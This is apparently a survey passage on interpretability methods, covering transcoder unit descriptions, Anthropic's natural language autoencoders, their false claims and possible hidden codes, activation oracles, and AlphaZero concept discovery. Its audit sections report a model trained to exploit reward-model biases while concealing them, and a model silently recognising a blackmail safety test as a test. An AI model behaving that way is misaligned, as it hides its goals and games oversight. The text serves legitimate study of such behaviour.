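Single neurons were therefore poor units to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used the units of a transcoder instead. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce the output of one component of a model from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. In one test in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a handful of transcoder units preserved most of a model's performance on a task, and matching that took many more ordinary neurons.

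Paulo and Belrose rewrote part of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M:

1. They trained a transcoder to imitate the layer's MLP, the part without attention. It has 32,768 units, of which 32 are active at any point in a text.
2. For each unit, a language model read passages in which the unit was active and summed up the pattern in one sentence.
3. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, read each sentence together with a new passage and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last fragment of the passage fitted the sentence.
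4. Paulo and Belrose converted the ratings into activations and kept the 32 highest. They multiplied each of these by its unit's output direction, added the results, and gave Pythia the total in place of the MLP's own output.

Testing this on 10,000 passages took about 327 million ratings. Even so, English replaced only the part of the calculation that determines when each unit is active. The output directions and a direct connection from the transcoder's input to its output were still lists of numbers.

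The researchers measured the damage by Pythia's loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the fragment that actually comes next. The original model's loss was about 3.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of 4%. To make the increases easier to interpret, they compared each altered model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training:

| What replaces the MLP | Training at which the original Pythia did about as well |
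|---|---|
| The transcoder, with its real activations | 25% |
| The transcoder, with all activations simulated from English | 10–15% |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | about the same as the line above |
| The simulated version without converting the ratings | almost none |

The English version was therefore hardly better than deleting the part it was meant to explain. When Paulo and Belrose simulated only a random subset of the units, the result was worse than setting those units to zero. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder in place of the transcoder.

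The main problem was false alarms. In a typical passage, 32 units are active and 32,736 are not. If the simulator correctly recognised 99% of the inactive units, it would still report about 327 of them as active, about ten times the number of units that are active. It recognised only about 80%, so it would wrongly report more than 6,500. Even if it also caught all 32 active units, only about one report in 200 would be correct. A description can look accurate beside the passages it was based on and still be useless for this task, because it fits too many other passages.

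An average unit is active only about once in 1,000 fragments, so Paulo and Belrose kept just the highest ratings for each unit and set the rest to zero. They then rescaled the ratings they kept to the sizes of the unit's real activations. This conversion removed most of the false alarms, but it also removed many correct predictions, because the simulator often gave its highest ratings to the wrong passages.

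The comparison with deletion depends on how well this conversion works. Paulo and Belrose estimated the conversion from a limited sample. When they instead matched the ratings to the real activations on the test passages themselves, the rewritten model did better than the one with the output set to zero. They expect a sample ten times as large to have a similar effect, but lacked the resources to check. The descriptions therefore probably have some value. But the conversion also uses information about the real units that is not in the English descriptions, so even a better result would not be due to the descriptions alone.

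Even a perfect English description of a transcoder's units would describe the original model only to the extent that the transcoder works the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats a warning from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict a component's outputs without using the same mechanism. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the component's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input, which would rule out some shortcuts.

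### Whether the fault lies with English, the describer or the units

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the vagueness of English. One of GPT-4's descriptions is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". People can clear up vague wording by asking each other what they meant, but nobody could rely on GPT-4's answer to that question. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language instead.

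English doesn't have to be vague, though. "Full stops but not question marks" is clear, and English can express anything a program can if we allow enough words, since someone could read the program's instructions aloud. It is harder to be both accurate and short. A 20-word sentence carries perhaps 100 to 200 bits of information, while the activation of each unit in Paulo and Belrose's transcoder depends on 768 weights, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. Much of that precision may be unnecessary, and Llama also uses a great deal of its own knowledge to interpret the sentence. Even so, one sentence is probably not enough for every unit.

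There is also clear evidence that the describer is partly at fault. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and GPT-4's descriptions improved when it looked for counterexamples. The neuron for "days of the week" seems to have been sensitive to a preceding "on", which a longer English description could have mentioned. Paulo and Belrose's describer received only passages in which a unit was active, so little prompted it to mention what does not activate the unit. They suggest showing it pairs of very similar units and asking how they differ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) mentions that one description may fit several unrelated features, a problem these comparisons might help with. If ten units all have the description "words related to food", a simulator can't use it to predict which of them will be active.

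However, some neurons and features may have no good description. Huang and colleagues found that most of the words that activated a neuron without fitting its description formed coherent groups of their own, unrelated to that description. An accurate description of such a neuron would be a list of separate topics. Sparse features are supposed to avoid this by representing one thing each, but *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes features that divide a single concept between them arbitrarily. For example, two features might respond to different mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets of terms. The description "mathematical terms" seems to fit both features, but it is wrong about every term that activates only one of them.

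Kim and colleagues built a tool to help researchers identify which kind of failure they are dealing with. They applied it to 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Three language models describe each feature independently, and three automatic measures score each description. A person first compares similar features to see whether they split a concept arbitrarily. Then the person looks at passages that activate a feature and tries to find the pattern before reading the descriptions. If the person finds a pattern in spelling or context that the descriptions miss, the problem is in the descriptions. If the person finds no pattern either, Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the feature. A classifier trained on these judgements predicts them for features that nobody has inspected.

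This is a sensible way to separate the causes, but the last inference is uncertain because a person who finds no pattern may be looking at noise or at a pattern that people have no word for. OpenAI raised the second possibility about neurons in 2023. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the three describers is also limited evidence, because language models may share biases.

The scores are another weak point. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, a good description could have failed because Llama 3 8B applied it badly. Testing this would require giving the same descriptions to a different model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in description scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in the evaluation data that allow explanations to be scored without being read.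 The survey of sparse autoencoders therefore recommends treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it on difficult cases that do not fit it. It also lists controls in which researchers randomise parts of the autoencoder or of the model under study. If the descriptions still score well, the scores do not reflect anything the model learned, just as a flexible translation is not evidence about training if it also works on an untrained network.

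English descriptions of GPT-2's neurons probably fail mostly because of the neurons themselves, which mix unrelated topics and did not affect the model's answers when changed one at a time. For transcoder units and other sparse features, more of the error comes from the describer and the reader, and better methods could reduce it. None of the experiments shows that English is incapable of the task, since they allowed only about a sentence per unit and did not test how accuracy grows with longer descriptions. Another approach is to describe the whole activation at once, so that the description can focus on what matters in a particular passage.

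## Natural language autoencoders: describing an internal state and rebuilding it from the description

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a method for describing a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. They judge each description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into another form and then reconstruct the input from that form. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a few dictionary entries, and a natural language autoencoder converts it into English. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method.

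### A verbaliser and a reconstructor

The method uses two language models, which both start as copies of the target, the model that researchers want to understand:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one point in the text and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where one of the prompt's words would be. It writes a description of up to about 500 fragments of text.
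3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the chosen one, reads the description but never sees the activation. It outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
4. The training procedure compares this list with the original activation and adjusts both models to make the error smaller.

The error, or loss, is an average over many activations h and the descriptions the verbaliser writes for them:

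loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation. To calculate ‖h − ĥ‖², we subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. If the activation (0.6, 0.8) comes back as (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the measure that Zhong and colleagues used to compare the clock and pizza formulas:

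FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The symbol h̄ stands for the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.4 from h̄, a loss of 0.08 gives an FVE of 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, through small adjustments that reduce its error. The verbaliser can't learn this way because one word can't be changed gradually into another, so it learns by trial and error. In the versions for openly available models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

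The loss does not reward readable text, and in some early runs the verbaliser's output became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore introduced a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five most important things a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during joint training discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style.

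Claude wrote the summaries with a prompt to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions resemble an inner monologue partly because of this prompt. Their style is therefore no evidence that the target thinks in such sentences.

The method also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of joint training on 16 high-end chips. Describing every activation becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand fragments.

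### Changing a poem by editing its description

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet, following "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model has planned its rhyme.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. The researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a direction, Δ, and added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

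new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and α is the strength of the change. With α = 0.5, the added piece is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The change succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were partly incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or that the model may spread it over several points in the text. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. In the older Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

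This is good evidence for one theme of the description but not for the rest, which includes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. The added direction might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan.

A second experiment avoids this last problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewards even numbers. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description, so that it described a penalty for even numbers, and added the resulting direction in the same way. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. Neither word appears in the answer, so the edit cannot have worked by promoting a word that does. However, the model's choice of even numbers depended on small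 details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Opus 4.6.

### Hidden codes and false claims

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, a spelling mistake or the order of the paragraphs might come to stand for some property of the activation that is not described in the text. The reconstructor would then use information that a person reading the description would miss.

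Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French before the reconstructor received them. The FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or cut a description to two or three sentences. But these changes also remove information, so the FVE would probably fall sharply even without a code.

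False claims are a more serious problem. The researchers ran the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had another model check each claim in the descriptions against the text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular chronicle. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the text.

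The reconstructor is not much help in finding these mistakes. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too inconsistent for judging individual claims. As training continued, the writing got worse and the share of false claims stayed roughly the same.

The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. Scores rose, sometimes only slightly, on five tests where the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%.

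### Searching for hidden motives and signs of testing

Anthropic developed the method partly for audits, in which investigators try to find out whether a model has motives it does not disclose. One test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to behave badly. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams uncovered the objective of a similarly trained model.

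Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an automated agent. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that used a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, which Dubach puts at four to five times the baseline. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

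Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agents could search the collection containing the invented documents, a simple search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. The natural language autoencoder's advantage is that it can succeed without the training data. However, at least 85% of these attempts failed, and a verbaliser may miss concepts it cannot put into words, so an auditor who finds nothing can conclude very little.

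Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and that he was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

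The researchers measured how often this happens in 16 evaluations. They described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Dubach reports 26% for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, while Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports less than 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to let the company train on them.

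Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes its situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure rose and fell when expected. It tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more like real requests. It also rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. These results support using the measure to compare situations, but they do not show how often the model recognises a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

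### Rebuilding an activation from false statements

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that it does not show that the description is true. If a verbaliser writes "about dogs" whenever the text is about cats, and "about cats" whenever it is about dogs, the reconstructor can learn to reverse the two and rebuild both activations perfectly, although every description is false.

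Reconstruction is therefore an input-output test, since it only checks that the rebuilt activation matches the original. The reconstructor can rebuild the activation even from a false description, much as a sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Paraphrasing the description would not expose the false claim about cats and dogs, because a faithful paraphrase would repeat it.

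Šekrst and Geld compare this with the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Training can make the written steps fit the answer without making them an accurate account of how the model reached it. Psychologists have found a similar problem in people, whose stated reasons for their behaviour can differ from its actual causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their loss requires a description to be related in meaning to the activation.

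Zhang and Turner tested whether this could happen by training several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and changing only the summaries used in the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also discusses this experiment.

In the mildest version, every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, as the Roman senator Cato is supposed to have ended his speeches. The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to every description. Joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, probably because descriptions had a length limit and the sentence took up space without helping reconstruction. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps.

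Zhang and Turner then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. For one advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner compared the resulting autoencoder with one that had started from ordinary summaries:

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
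| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8, not convincing to a reader. The two autoencoders were almost equally good at reconstruction, but one produced about ten times as many true claims as the other. Joint training did little to correct the false start, and it made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less accurate.

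Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details may be enough for reconstruction. Even in summaries meant to be false, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about cooking and another about law, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two topics apart.

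If the first explanation is right, the FVE gives us some information about the few details that matter for reconstruction and almost none about the rest. If the second is right, false claims may carry the information the reconstructor uses, and a reader who takes them literally will be misled even about that information. Both may be true, but the evidence for the first is stronger.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Larger models may do better. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were true, although the FVE was only 0.61, lower than for either autoencoder in the table. Nobody would deliberately start an audit from false summaries, so the experiment does not show that ordinary descriptions are as bad as these, but it does show that a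 high FVE is not evidence that they are better.

### Whether a description tells us more than the text

Even a true description may tell us nothing new about a model. A description might say that a conversation is about trademark law, but anyone can find that out by reading the conversation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalisers provide privileged information, meaning information that someone can get by looking inside a model but not by prompting it.

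They tested two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training for reading it. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions concerned facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model just the original text and the question:

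| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than the model that saw only the text. These questions therefore can't show that LIT revealed what the target knew, even though it scored 64%.

Li and colleagues then made up people and trained a target model on their biographies. When a person's attributes fitted common associations with their name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. With invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the biographies. It gave correct answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and question, and these answers came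 from its own training rather than from the target.

This study did not test natural language autoencoders, but the problem may be harder to notice in them. Their verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so it usually has the same knowledge. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the verbaliser started as a copy of the deliberately misaligned model, which had already been trained on text about the imaginary Oxford study. The verbaliser may have recognised chocolate in a recipe and added the study from its own knowledge. That would still be useful to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the target, but it would not show that the target was using it when it wrote the recipe.

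Better evidence comes from models with secrets that the verbaliser has never learned. Some of it comes from activation oracles, which are language models that take activations as input and answer any question about them. Anthropic trained its oracles to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after the point where an activation came from. The researchers then applied the oracles to models with additional training. One of these models played a game in which it gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The researchers took activations from the point where its reply began and asked the oracle for the word. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method.

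Anthropic had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before those models learned their secrets, so the oracles could not simply recall the secret word. In these tasks, they seem to have obtained privileged information, which, as Denamganaï notes, a person could not get from the conversation.

Oracles can still go wrong by inferring too much. In Anthropic's example, a model's internal state may contain several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationality might draw this conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. A natural language autoencoder isn't given a question, so its mention that a user is Russian is better evidence than an oracle's answer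 to "Is the user Russian?" However, an investigator cannot make it address a particular topic.

Natural language autoencoders can also uncover a word that a model has been trained to conceal. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the trained version's. The autoencoder's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the versions they tested. The most informative activations came from the standard text before the user's message, so the model did not have to write a reply.

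Blasi Núñez and colleagues also combined activations from separate words. Subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give a result that resembles the activation for "queen". Across thousands of such analogies, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted one. No single text had produced these activations, so the verbaliser was not just reconstructing an input, but it may have completed some of the analogies from its own knowledge.

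Verbalisers can therefore provide privileged information, but we cannot tell from a correct description whether they have. Much of what the released autoencoders produce may be ordinary summary. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin found that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbaliser, though about 20% to 60% of the improvement from joint training is lost. If the descriptions mostly concerned details specific to one model, we would expect a greater loss.

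### Identifying an activation without describing it

Denamganaï measured how well descriptions distinguish true claims from false ones, using Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Each test compared two descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation won.

The first test compared the right description of a conversation with descriptions of other conversations. The right one won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the right description with a copy in which another model had changed a single claim. For instance, the model changed the topic of a user's question from trademark compliance to copyright. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With just 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%,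 so the true figure could be no better than chance.

Making one claim in a description false barely affected the reconstruction. Denamganaï measured the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. Changing a single claim increased the angle by only 0.06 degrees, less than the 1.78 degrees from a light rewording that kept every claim true. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by an average of 23.86 degrees.

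A private code does not seem to be the cause. Having an outside model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning typically did only 2.1% as much damage as using a description from another conversation. Shuffling the words did 15.2% as much. These results largely agree with Anthropic's own tests. Denamganaï blames the training, which never requires a description to rule out a false alternative, and proposes rewarding descriptions that do.

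The 60.2% figure depends on the assumption that the original descriptions are true, which Zhang and Turner's results for the same target model make doubtful. If an original claim was also false, there is no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than the altered one. The experiment also covers only one autoencoder, and all the altered claims were about the conversation, so a person could check them by reading it. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter much more for oversight, but nobody has an independent record of the right answers. The reconstructor might handle those claims better or worse.

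*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) partly addresses this difficulty by testing claims about stories and marketplaces built from templates, so the researchers can calculate what each activation should contain without asking another model to judge. The paper seeks a remedy in training the target model as well as in improving the verbaliser.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, blames the requirement that the reconstructor produce a single activation. For example, if an activation is just one number, one description might leave 0 and 10 equally likely, while another might give 5 a probability of 3/4 and −5 and 15 a probability of 1/8 each. In both cases the best single guess is 5, with an average squared error of 25, so the two descriptions earn the same reward even though they contain different information.

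Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the range of activations that fit a description and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the real activation likely. On models from three families, this kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training while limiting the growth of unsupported details and bad writing. Chen found that unsupported details increase under ordinary training, whereas Anthropic found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its Claude models. The difference may come from the models or how the researchers counted claims.

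### Themes, repetition and independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that readers should not trust individual claims. They advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that appear at several points in the text. When they compared descriptions from the last ten fragments of each passage, recurring claims were more likely to be true.

This advice is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it seems because neighbouring activations have much in common, and a verbaliser may make the same error about all of them. The researchers tested the rule only on claims about the input. It may work less well for claims about a model's plans, where a verbaliser could repeatedly make the same mistaken inference.

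The researchers' best safeguard is to confirm a description by other methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that some of its training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. The descriptions led them to the faulty training data, but that data would be convincing evidence of the cause even if many details in the descriptions were wrong.

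In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, supported this account. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion is less secure, because the other method supported only the account of where the number came from and did not test whether the model intended to mislead the user.

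## Chess ideas and invented words: concepts that have no name

A natural language autoencoder has to describe every activation in words that people already use. If a model represents something that English has no word for, the verbaliser can only paraphrase it or leave it out. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this happens all the time, and that people will have to invent words to understand AI systems and to give them precise instructions.

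### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. The network may have represented some general pattern on the board that Go players had never identified.

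Other concepts look shared by humans and machines but may not be. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A familiar label encourages researchers to stop looking for differences, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a small M after it, for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

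A successful new word also has a useful amount of detail. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, but people can use both in many situations. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would be useless. Similarly, a list of a network's weights is too detailed to help anyone, and the statement that a chess program sometimes gives up pieces for a better position is too broad to predict its moves. New words can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

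One objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts, since they already write poems and emails much as people do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a system that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do, so the gap between its concepts and ours will probably widen. Their argument is more convincing for a program that learned Go than for a language model, which learned most of what it can do from human writing.

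Another objection is that we already have enough words, because we can always write a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept, but they answer that long descriptions are clumsy. They ask us to imagine describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. The concession makes their conclusion much weaker than their title, because English may be able to describe a machine's concepts and lack only short names for them.

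### When a name would help

Whether a new word would help depends on why we don't have one. Perhaps nobody has needed it yet. People were reading bad news on their phones for longer than they meant to before anyone called it doomscrolling, and they could have described the habit in a sentence. Naming such a concept saves time and makes it easier to discuss.

A concept may instead be too intricate for a description to be useful. Suppose a feature responds to several hundred phrases with nothing obvious in common. A list of the phrases would describe the feature accurately, but nobody could remember it. A name would let researchers refer to the feature, but wouldn't teach them what it covers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect new words to work best for concepts just beyond what a learner could understand without help, an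 idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

There might also be concepts that no human could grasp, however good the teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". If a model relied heavily on them, inventing words for them would not help.

When researchers can't describe a feature, it is hard to tell whether they lack a word for it, the patience to work it out, or the kind of mind needed to understand it. A successful explanation is more informative, because it shows that people can understand the concept.

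### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can understand everything important about how an intelligence behaves, if its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. They may need a lot of time, good explanations, and aids such as notes and computers. The weak version claims this only for most of the important behaviour, so it allows for some alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either version and don't define the class of complexity, but they think interpretability research can succeed only if at least the weak version holds.

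They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another one can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch, whose work inspired the principle, thinks people are universal in a similar way and can understand anything that can be explained. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because someone who can carry out every step of a calculation may still not understand it.

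The history of science is better support for the optimist's view. Our ancestors had no words for electric fields or curved space, and people now learn about both at university. Networks that generalise must also have picked up regularities in their training data, and explanations describe regularities. However, a regularity compact enough for a computer may still be too long for a person to grasp.

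Noam Chomsky has pointed out that a rat can't learn to run a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers. People are animals with limited brains too, so it would be surprising if they could understand everything. An optimist can reply that people differ in kind from rats because they have language and can write things down. But even with writing, no one has yet produced an explanation of the four-colour theorem that a person can hold in mind.

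The principle is also hard to test. As long as the class of complexity has no definition, a defender of the strong version can place any incomprehensible concept outside it. For the weak version, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the fraction of variance explained, but the small remainder could include whatever makes a model dangerous. Experiments can at least show whether people can learn particular concepts from a machine.

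### Looking for ideas in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

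Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among the network's activations, and they look for directions that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another:

1. They keep only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, choose different moves. These positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
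2. They compare the continuation that the search prefers with inferior ones that it rejects.
3. They look for a direction v on which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the numbers in v as few and as small as possible.

In symbols, with z⁺ for an activation from the preferred continuation and z⁻ for one from a rejected continuation, they solve:

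minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The preferred continuation gives the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and a rejected one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) qualifies because the preferred continuation scores higher at both steps, 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because the preferred continuation scores lower at the second step, 2 against 3. Any practical version must also exclude (0, 0), which meets the condition trivially because it makes every score 0. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

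The researchers tested the method on concepts that already have names. Directions for the chess pieces satisfied the condition on about 99% of new positions, and directions for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program, did so on about 76%. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme could improve AlphaZero's choice of moves in puzzles on that theme, so AlphaZero uses at least some of these directions.

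Many of the directions that Schut and colleagues found applied to only one position or represented something players already knew, so they tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They eliminated 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

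The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its direction better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than one candidate in 50 survived both filters.

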